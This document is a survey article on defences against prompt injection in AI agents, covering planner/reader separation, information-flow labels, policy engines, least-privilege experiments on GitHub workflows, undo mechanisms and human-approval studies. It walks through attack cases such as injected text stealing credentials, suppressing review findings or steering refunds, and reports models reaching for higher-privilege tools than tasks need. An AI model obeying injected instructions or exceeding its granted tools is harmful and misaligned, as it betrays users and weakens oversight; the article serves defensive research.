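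Suppose a user asks for three emails to be summarised and the summary sent to a colleague. The planner produces a plan to fetch the emails, have the reader summarise them, and send the result to that colleague. Instructions injected into an email can make the summary wrong or empty, but they cannot add a recipient or a second message. This guarantee, called *control-flow integrity*, is that only the planner determines which actions can occur, in what order and under what conditions. It holds whatever the reader outputs, provided the user's request is trustworthy and the software carries out the plan correctly.

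CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops this pattern. Its planner writes the whole plan as a short program, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from and who may read it, so it can check a policy before each tool call. These policies also help protect the contents of an action, but someone has to write them.

The design works less well when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Because the planner has no access to the screen, its plans must cover every likely situation in advance. They averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in AgentDojo, a benchmark whose tools have clearly defined functions. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, leading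 models kept at most 57% of their performance when the separation was added, although some smaller open models improved by up to 19%.

### Labels that travel with the data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planner see more data and restricts what it may do afterwards. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When a model processes several pieces together, its output inherits the restrictions of all of them. For example, a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both documents may read it.

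Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows consequential actions only if they result from trusted data alone. Another allows data to be sent only to people its label permits to read it. FIDES keeps untrusted data in variables so that the planner's context stays trusted, and the planner can query a quarantined reader about their contents. A task can also use a looser policy, such as one that requires a message's recipient, but not its text, to come from trusted data.

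Costa and colleagues prove a property called *explicit secrecy*, under which confidential data never flows directly to anywhere an unauthorised observer could see it. This property does not prevent indirect leaks. If an agent sends an email only when an account is overdrawn, anyone who sees that the email was sent can learn about the overdraft without reading it. The guarantee depends on correct labels, trusted tool descriptions and a policy that fits the task.

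In tests on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent running GPT-4o carried out 152 injected tasks, and none succeeded once the policies were on. The protection also considerably reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
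| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On a simple average of the four groups, utility fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's errors in handling variables, and a better model reduces it. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. The researchers also knew which fields the benchmark's attacks used and labelled those as untrusted. A company would have to decide which fields to label without knowing where the attacks will come from.

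Labels can also spread to outputs that never used the labelled data. *Sightline*, by Xu and colleagues, describes a tool that estimates which inputs a model actually used. It removed about half of the unnecessary labels in an agent, and it can be set to miss about 1% of the real connections between inputs and outputs on average. That rate depends on future inputs resembling those used to set the tool, and an attacker has good reason to write inputs that don't.

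*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that the drawbacks of these defences should be measured mainly by their effect on the agent's autonomy rather than on task completion. The table above would not show the drawback of an agent that finishes every task but keeps stopping for approval.

### Numbers and choices instead of text

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader send information back to the planner, but only as whole numbers, decimals, yes/no values or choices from a fixed list. None of these can hold an instruction. Lists of values must be short, because a long series of numbers could spell out a message.

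They built three agents to test the idea. In the shopping agent, the reader scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The planner receives the median scores and the number of reviews. In the calendar agent, the reader picks suggested meeting times from a fixed list. In the bug-fixing agent, the reader describes a bug report by category, file number and line numbers.

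Without the defence, attacks succeeded against 31.7% of the eligible shopping tasks, 63% of the calendar tasks and 98.9% of the bug reports. With it, no attack succeeded. Utility barely changed for shopping (21.8% before, 22.4% after) and scheduling (90% and 91%), but the share of bugs fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. The difference makes sense, since it is easier to choose a meeting time from a fixed list than to fit an explanation of a software fault into one. Designers therefore have to find a suitable format for each task, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find one for bug reports.

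The guarantee covers only new instructions. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still get the reader to return misleading values. An attacker who posts enough fake reviews could also raise the median score without injecting anything.

### A false answer in a permitted field

This gap limits all of these designs. For example, a shop might use a planner that never sees customers' messages. A quarantined reader answers yes or no to one question about each refund claim, "Did the item arrive damaged?", and a script pays if the answer is yes. A customer whose item arrived intact writes a message that gets the reader to answer yes. The shop then pays a false claim, even though no instruction reached the planner, the answer had the right type, and the script followed the plan exactly.

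Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may allow a yes/no value from untrusted data to trigger a consequential action, because such a value limits the attacker's influence to one bit of information. They did not test this option. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, but it is enough to determine whether the shop pays a refund, and limiting the information does not limit the amount of money. A stricter policy would block actions based on the untrusted answer, so the shop would need another way to approve refunds.

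Dongol analyses a similar case in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*. A support desk may send order details only to a customer who supplies the right name and postcode. A quarantined model compares the customer's email with the stored details and answers yes or no. An attacker who knows neither the name nor the postcode can send an email that persuades the model to answer yes for any customer. The fix is to have the model only extract the name and postcode from the email, and have ordinary code compare them with the record. The attacker can still control what the model extracts, but now has to know the right details. This works because the shop has a trustworthy record of those details. It usually has no such record of a parcel's condition.

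A false value can also end up in an action's details. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in an email, a planner that can't see the email can verify that paying is the right kind of action, but not that the amount or payee is correct, according to *PlanGuard* (2026). Similarly, under Dongol's definition of integrity, a second payment is an attack because the plan contains only one, but an injected change of payee is not, because an ordinary invoice naming the attacker would have produced the same payment. A list of approved payees would stop the payment to the attacker, but not a second payment to a company on the list.

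Plans with many branches give an attacker more options. In *branch steering*, the attacker shows the agent something false so that it takes a harmful branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87.8% of 74 such attacks succeeded against the adapted version of CaMeL, compared with 90.5% against an ordinary agent without the separation. The adapted version lacks CaMeL's data policies, so the result shows that control-flow integrity alone does little against this kind of attack, but it doesn't show how the complete CaMeL would perform.

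Their own system, COBRA, sets limits for each branch before the agent sees any untrusted content, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may submit. It blocked all 199 attacks in their benchmark and kept 97% of utility. Across four benchmarks by other researchers, it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. COBRA does not check whether the condition for taking a branch is true or count how often an agent repeats a permitted action. If the user's permission depends on a fact that only untrusted content can supply, the planner is supposed to ask the user. The shop in the refund example could do the same, which would take a person's time, or it could cap the amount of each automatic refund. A cap would limit the shop's loss to the cap multiplied by the number of refunds it allows, though the answers could still be false.

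### Whether injection will ever go away

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that organisations may never eliminate prompt injection, because a model cannot keep instructions and data apart as a database can. He advises them to manage it as a permanent risk by assuming that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools allow, limiting those tools with ordinary software, and distrusting products that promise to "stop" injection. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use of a language model. He fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused for a decade before safer defaults made it rare.

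The best reply is that a system can be secure even if its model is not. The proofs above assume that the model follows every injected instruction, and the protected systems still prevent specified kinds of harm. This reply addresses a pessimistic reading of David C's article more than the article itself, which recommends such designs and cites CaMeL's paper as an early example. The history of SQL injection also supports the reply, because safer tools solved most of that problem without requiring every programmer to become careful. Agent frameworks could likewise separate planning from reading by default.

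A second reply, drawn from practice, is that models resist injection much better than they did, and a small remaining risk may be worth accepting. Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode the default for most paying customers of Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent asks for permission less often in this mode, and he took the change as a sign of great confidence. The loss formula supports this reply where the reachable effects are minor and reversible. It supports it much less where one successful attack could be ruinous, because attackers can keep trying and reuse whatever works.

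Neither reply helps much when the stranger's text is the evidence for the judgment. An employer can prevent text in a CV from triggering emails or changing another applicant's score. But the text has to be able to influence its own applicant's score, because that score is supposed to be based on the CV.

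## Tests of least privilege

Text that a model judges will always have some influence on the judgment, so defenders mostly try to limit the actions the judgment can trigger. Isbarov and colleagues tested this approach on the GitHub workflows they had attacked with GitInject. They removed permissions one at a time, then reran both the attacks and some ordinary work.

The tests used nine attacks, each delivered through a proposed change to a project. Four tried to steal a credential, four tried to make a review omit a planted flaw, and one ran up the owner's bill. The five ordinary tasks were code reviews, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing out-of-date documentation. Every attack and task ran five times under each restriction.

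| Restriction | Attacks that worked | Ordinary tasks completed | What survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Everything |
| Repository credential not stored | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Theft of a Gemini key, four manipulated reviews, billing |
| Tools restricted | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Four manipulated reviews, billing |
| Instruction files removed | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | One theft and one manipulated review through the change's description, billing |
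| Trusted authors only | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Nothing in this test |
| Advisory permissions only | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Everything |
| Inexpensive combination (credential, tools and files) | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | One manipulated review through the description, billing |
| Inexpensive combination plus trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | Nothing in this test |

### What each restriction cuts

A one-line setting stops GitHub's standard copying step from saving the workflow's access token on the machine. This blocked three of the four attempted thefts. The fourth could still take a Gemini key, which the agent's program holds while it runs. The setting had no drawbacks in the test, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it to every project that uses the step, with or without an AI agent.

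The tool restriction removed the shell commands an agent could use to search the machine. It stopped all four thefts, but the one ordinary task that needed a shell also failed. The restriction may not block every route to a credential, because an agent that can still write files could leave something harmful for a later step to run. The researchers did not rule this out.

Removing instruction files worked against both thefts and manipulated reviews. The workflow deleted every Markdown file from the contributor's copy before the agent started, so the agent's software had no planted file to load as the owner's instructions, and six attacks failed. However, AI companies decide which files their agents obey, and the list keeps growing. Gemini's tool also loads commands from TOML files, and Anthropic's GitHub integration supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Nobody tested these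 as attack routes in this experiment, but a Markdown filter would miss them.

The inexpensive combination lost only one ordinary task, as did restricting tools alone and removing files alone, which suggests that the two measures cause the same task to fail. Isbarov and colleagues recommend this combination as the baseline for projects that accept outside contributions.

Accepting only trusted authors stopped every attack in the test because they all came from outsiders. The filter does not make the reviewer harder to fool, and it would not help against an instruction file that a maintainer had already merged. Its score of 4 of 5 is also a poor guide to how much it would disrupt a particular project, since a project that gets most of its contributions from strangers would lose most of its automated reviews.

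With five ordinary tasks, each failure lowers the completion rate by 20 percentage points. If the tasks were a random sample, completing four of five would be compatible with a true rate from 38% to 96%. The researchers also ran the same attacks against every restriction, so an attack success rate of zero does not show whether an attacker who knew about the restriction could get past it.

### Why advisory permissions stopped none of the attacks

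With advisory permissions, the agent can review a change but cannot merge it. All nine attacks still succeeded under this restriction because each met its criterion for success before any merge. A theft counted as successful when the credential leaked, a manipulated review when it left out the flaw, and the billing attack when the owner had to pay.

The restriction is still useful because it prevents automatic merges. If Isbarov and colleagues had counted automatic merges instead of missing findings, the four attacks on reviews would have failed, though changing the measure would not undo the theft of a credential.

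Manipulated reviews persisted after the tool restriction because an agent can leave something out of a review without using a tool. Only measures that kept the attacker's text from the model reduced the number of manipulated reviews.

### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given both narrow and broad tools use the broad ones only when they must, even with no attacker involved. Each of its 544 simulated tasks has three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools. Two models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task alone. In one task, a user asks to enrol a student in a course, and the agent can use the normal registration system or an administrator's tool that bypasses that system's checks.

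The first call to each lower-privilege tool returned a temporary error, such as a busy server, and a second call would have worked. The higher-privilege tools worked immediately. The researchers counted a violation if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before it had tried every lower-privilege one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B, just under 10% for GPT-5.2 and under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool at the outset in only 5 tasks, but in another 48 it chose one after temporary errors in one or two lower-privilege tools. The rates would therefore probably be lower in a system whose tools seldom fail.

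General safety training did not fix the problem. One method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A model can learn to refuse harmful requests and still use more powerful tools than harmless tasks need. Prompts telling models to prefer the least powerful tool, and to retry before switching to a more powerful one, helped somewhat, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail.

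Training aimed at this behaviour worked better. Yang and colleagues first trained models on examples of restrained tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with the weaker tools. The share of tasks in which Qwen3-8B used a more powerful tool than necessary fell to 27.0%, with little loss on general tests. Even that rate is a good reason not to give the model the powerful tool. The gain may also be smaller elsewhere, because the training tasks followed the same pattern as the test, including tools that fail once and then work.

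Models do worse when someone is attacking them. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 500 attack cases in each of two agent designs. On average, the attacks led the models to misuse their privileges in 90.55% of cases when the models chose each step as they went, and in 79.05% when they planned first.

### Policy engines

A policy engine is software that checks each tool call against rules before the call takes effect. Rules can cover a call's details as well as the tool's name, so an agent might be allowed to message only one person. The hard part is writing rules that fit each task.

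*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write the policies that limit an agent's tool calls. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading other emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes a broader policy. A logic solver, which contains no language model, checks whether each new policy permits any call that the old one did not. Progent applies narrower policies automatically, but broader ones need approval. If another email tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the attacker can at most get the model to request permission to forward it.

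On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every broader policy approved automatically to imitate a careless user. The first policy without updates reduced it to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were requests for more permission. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

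Shi and colleagues report that the agent stayed about as useful as before, but *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) later reported a substantial loss. Suresh and Gao ran Progent's released software with GPT-4o, and it completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with about 81% for the unprotected agent. The generated policies often blocked legitimate calls because they allowed only the values that the model had predicted from the task. Suresh and Gao were comparing Progent with their own system and ran each test once, but their explanation is plausible, since a policy written before the agent has read any data may omit values that the data will contain.

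The AgentCap system uses hand-written rules for each type of application and issues a short-lived token for each approved call. In the banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the recipient must appear in trusted content. With GPT-5.4, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 33.2% to zero, and completion of ordinary tasks fell by 7.2 percentage points. With GPT-4o, 5.1% of attacks still succeeded. Some only asked the agent to include a sentence in its answer, which involves no tool call, and others used details that the rules did not cover. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies the same two weaknesses in Progent, which does not check text outputs and relies on people to write rules by hand, where they make mistakes.

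These success rates combine the strength of the rules with the model's own resistance. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Sapien* by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent completely, then looking for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared a plain list of allowed tools with Sapien, Google's policy engine, whose rules can depend on what the agent has already done. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the plain list has to allow payments of any amount to anyone. Sapien can require the recipient and amount to match a transaction the agent has looked up.

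| Test | Attacks blocked by a list of tools | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 65% |

The list did much worse on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer office and programming tasks, because the attacks there used tools that the user's task also needed. AgentDojo's attacks more often require a tool unrelated to the task, which makes any tool restriction look effective. A company should expect results closer to Toolathlon's if an attacker can study what its agent does.

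More than 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien on either benchmark depended on the meaning of content, usually text that the agent was supposed to write. In one attack, the agent has to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to report a rejected candidate as a "strong hire". The agent uses the right tool to write to the right file, and only the verdict is false. Isbarov and colleagues found the same gap on GitHub with much less detailed rules.

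Tiffany and colleagues found that Sapien lost little utility, completing one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an unrestricted agent. The main drawback was the added time. A Toolathlon task took 679 seconds on average instead of 548, mostly because a model had to write the policy first.

A restricted agent's usefulness depends on whether it can still complete its task after a refusal. On Toolathlon, the agent found a permitted alternative within one retry for 84% of blocked actions, but on AgentDojo it recovered from only 31%, because the blocked call was often the payment or email that the user had asked for. In *APPA* (2026), without the system's suggestions for how to proceed after a refusal, an agent allowed no successful attacks but completed only 35.0% of tasks in one benchmark.

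Benchmarks can also miss harm that the rules allow. *NOMOS* (2026) turned an organisation's written policies into checks on tool calls. With these checks in place, AgentDojo recorded no completed attack on its banking tasks. But some injected instructions diverted payments to payees the user already knew, which the benchmark did not count as successful attacks. With one model, the agent also carried out the attacker's deletion orders in nine cases.

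A simple list can work better than a model's judgment when there are few right answers. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), two Claude models operating a cryptocurrency wallet proposed a deposit to a fake service that an attacker had planted in the documentation. A list of approved destinations blocked the deposit, while two versions of a model-based judge allowed the equivalent transaction.

### Agents that can only propose

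Another way to limit an agent's permissions is to stop it from changing anything directly. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this design in GitHub Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents on a project. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, so it keeps secrets away from the agent and checks every change before it takes effect.

The agent runs in a job with read-only permissions. To comment or open an issue, it produces a structured request for that action. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, another job scans the requests and any proposed code for injection, leaked secrets and malicious changes. Separate software with write permission applies them only after the scan. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* adds that workflows for proposed changes ignore outsiders' copies of the project unless the maintainers allow them.

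This design blocks the prompt-to-agent route to any change whose type is not on the list. The prompt-to-script route stays open, so the limits on each type matter. Google's labelling example, which Wang and colleagues examined, checked the labels but let the model choose which issues received them. The software that applies a request should set the target as well as the type of change.

A comment is a permitted output type, but it can hold almost any text. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. A public issue steered an agent that could read the organisation's private repositories and post what it found in a public comment. Limiting the agent to the repository it served would have kept the private material out of any comment it posted.

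GitHub's documents explain how the layers work but don't measure how many attacks get through. The best measurements of typed outputs come from experiments by Jacob and colleagues, in which restricting outputs to numbers and fixed choices stopped every injected instruction but made bug fixing much less successful. The evidence for size limits is weaker. *Trident* (2026) measures, in bits, how much untrusted content can influence the model that plans an agent's actions. In a replay of recorded runs with GPT-4.1, a 32-bit cap would have reduced attack success from 4.1% to 3.1% and the share of tasks completed under attack from 54.2% to 49.0%. The replay may overstate the drop in completed tasks, because a planner told about the cap could have planned differently. Still, most of Trident's protection came from its other defences.

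### Credentials, network access and data

Restrictions on credentials have some of the best evidence, including Isbarov and colleagues' result for the stored token. Suresh and Gao tested what happens when one agent passes authority to another. In AgentCap, the second agent's token covers the same action on the same resource as the first agent's, with an equal or smaller budget and lifetime. The software rejected all nine attempts to enlarge that authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. The researchers designed these scenarios themselves, but they resemble the ServiceNow attack, where a weak agent called on a stronger one. Khan's advice to Cline to use separate publishing credentials for preview and production software rests on reasoning about how the credentials work rather than on an experiment.

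Blocking network access stopped some of Isbarov and colleagues' early attempts to steal credentials, but their successful attacks used a public comment, which the workflow had to be allowed to post. Network limits therefore work best with limits on what the agent can read. A list of approved addresses can also leak a little information. Dongol proves that if injected text makes the agent request an approved address for one value of a secret and an unapproved address for another, an observer who can see whether the request went through learns which value it was.

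Developers often let agents read without restriction because reading changes nothing. In the Sapien tests, unrestricted reading accounted for 16% of the attacks that survived on AgentDojo, including one that only required the agent to visit the attacker's page. Tighter rules would stop those attacks but could also break tasks that require the agent to explore. For agents that read cloud logs, Shah recommends removing every tool that can change something. The logic is sound, but he tested only an instruction not to make repairs.

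### Limits on rate and spending

A cap on the number of actions limits the size of a loss but does not control which actions happen, so its protection depends on the order of events. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that may send one message per run. If an injected instruction in a stranger's email makes the assistant send a password reset code, that message uses up the allowance and the assistant's legitimate reply is refused. If the assistant sends its legitimate reply before it reads the stranger's email, the cap blocks every injected message.

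Suresh and Gao saw the same weakness in one of their test scenarios. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, while a version with only a time limit and a budget let eight calls through before the budget ran out.

Caps are more useful against attacks on the budget itself. In Isbarov and colleagues' billing attack, the description alone came to about 22,100 tokens, and the agent's software resent the whole conversation to the model at every step. The researchers suggest, but did not test, rejecting oversized contributions before calling the model, which would also reject some large but legitimate ones.

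*Persistent Billable State* (2026) proposes limits for this purpose, including caps on tokens per turn and per session and a cut-off once a run reaches a set cost. Its strict setting allows 8,000 tokens per turn, its moderate setting 20,000 and its relaxed setting 100,000. At these limits, the strict and moderate settings would stop the oversized description, but the relaxed one would not.

### Undo

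*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that agents use into five classes by how fully someone could reverse their effects. The most harmless class, which includes read-only tools, contains 62.1% of them, and the least reversible class contains 21.5%. More than half of the 203 tools outside the most harmless class are in the least reversible one. Sending information to an outsider belongs in the least reversible class because people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted.

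These figures are rough. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI and agreed with only 75. He considered 67 of the tools harder to reverse than labeled, so the labels may be too optimistic.

Their recovery tests show that an agent's changes can be hard to undo even when a backup exists. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy also erased the colleague's work. Merging the versions preserved edits to separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, the documented way to undo a commit did not fully restore a project that had been in the middle of a merge. The same problem would arise if nobody noticed an attack for a week, because a great deal of legitimate work might by then depend on the altered files.

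Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recorded agent runs to test a rule that makes software ask for approval before actions that are hard to reverse. Their rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval before anything is written. The whole difference came from their rule treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Under either rule, the software would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per ordinary run.

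*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that restore only the agent's own memory. The survey found that even fewer could reverse outside effects, such as payments or deletions.

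## Studies of human approval

Several of the defences described so far depend in the end on a person's approval. A human checkpoint stops a harmful action with probability

P(stopped) = P(shown) × P(refused | shown)

Human approval stops a bad action only if the software shows the action to a person and that person recognises it as bad and refuses it. Designers often assume that people will refuse nearly every bad action they are shown. In the main approval experiments of 2026, the average share refused ranged from about 14% to 76%, depending on who reviewed the actions and what the screen told them.

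### Where to put the person

| Checkpoint | What the person decides on | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every action | Each action before it takes effect | The number of requests wears people out |
| Risky actions only | Actions that a rule or a model has flagged | A harmful action may not be flagged |
| Whole plan | The intended steps, before the agent starts | The agent may meet false information later |
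| Sample | A random share of the actions | Everything outside the sample goes ahead |
| Delay with a veto | Any pending action, for a limited time | Nobody has to look |

Products often combine these kinds of oversight. OpenAI's browser agent Operator had three levels, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

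A system that asks for approval only for risky actions must first decide which actions are risky. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research system in which a model decides this. The model is instructed to require approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, and whenever it is unsure. The person's protection then depends on a further model judgment, because the person is never asked about a harmful action that the model considers routine.

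Other systems ask the user for one decision about a whole plan, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives examples. If the user approves the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, an attacker cannot have written it but may still supply details such as an invoice's payee, as with the separate planner described earlier. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four oversight strategies with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but participants did not become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared.

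Sampling works better against a campaign than against a single attack. Suppose a shop checks a random 5% of refunds before paying them, and its reviewers recognise 60% of the manipulated ones. The chance of stopping a given manipulated refund is 3%. If an attacker submits 50, the chance of stopping at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%, and the shop can then look for the others. If the shop instead delays every refund so that reviewers can veto it, they have a chance to stop any of them, but refunds that nobody checks are still paid.

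*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that only 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed every step an agent took. Participants tended to supervise an agent less as their confidence in it grew, and several said they skipped its displayed reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention. The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* oversaw agents by setting limits in advance, planning tasks with them, watching them work and reviewing the results. If trust reduces scrutiny, people may check an agent least closely after it has worked well for months, which could be when it first reads an attacker's text.

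### What Claude Code's users approve

Claude Code used to ask most users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts.

A 97% approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of requests if that many were harmless. Anthropic thinks that most prompts concern safe, routine commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they evidently pay attention to some requests. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates is a poor measure of how well they detect danger.

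Anthropic therefore tested people with a request that everyone should refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's classifier, a model that allows or blocks proposed actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The published totals imply the following breakdown.

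| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the ones who approved quickly from the start.

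These results warrant caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the study to justify a change to it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they could not lose their own files or an employer's data by mistake. Developers working on their own projects might be more careful, but to match the classifier they would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

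Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier decides. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been working on riskier systems.

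By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A checkpoint can therefore fail because people find it tiresome and bypass it, which reduces the first factor in the formula to zero.

### A classifier in the person's place

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as it was in March 2026. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the user's project go ahead without a check. Most other actions go through a fast first stage that leans towards blocking, and a second stage reasons about any that the first flags.

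| Error | Test cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked a harmless action | 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed an action beyond what the user had authorised | 52 real actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed an attempt to leak data | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, and the Wilson method gives a range of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The classifier missed 11% in the August study, but the commands in that study were clearly dangerous, whereas the earlier ones looked like overenthusiastic attempts to help. Because the commands differed in this way, the lower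 rate is weak evidence that the classifier had improved.

Replacing the person with a classifier adds another model judgment that software acts on automatically. An attacker who could manipulate both the agent and the classifier would get past the checkpoint without anyone seeing a prompt. To make this harder, Anthropic withholds two kinds of text from the classifier:

- The agent's own messages, because a manipulated agent could use them to argue that a harmful action is safe.
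- The results of the agent's tools, such as web pages and files, because a stranger's text usually enters through them.

Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Unlike the screening models that OpenAI found inadequate, it does not read the attacker's own text. If a web page leads the agent to send a password to an outside address, the classifier reads the attempt, which the user never asked for, but not the page's reasons for it. The drawback is that the classifier lacks context. If an agent tries to cancel a particular job, for example, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. The attacker may also retain some influence, because the manipulated agent writes the tool call that the classifier reads.

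Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off, so the test could barely measure what the classifier added. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that Anthropic has solved the problem. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Other researchers have found weaknesses in the screens on which people approve actions.

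Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even though people did much worse than the classifier in the study. The advice makes sense if people pay more attention when requests are rare and the stakes are obvious, but the study did not test this.

### Two experiments with more frequent bad requests

Yan (2026) tested human approval in an independently funded, preregistered study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. No attacker was involved in the assistant's overreach.

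| Who decided | Overreaching actions blocked | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model for routine actions, the participant for the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Four standing rules that the participant had written | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

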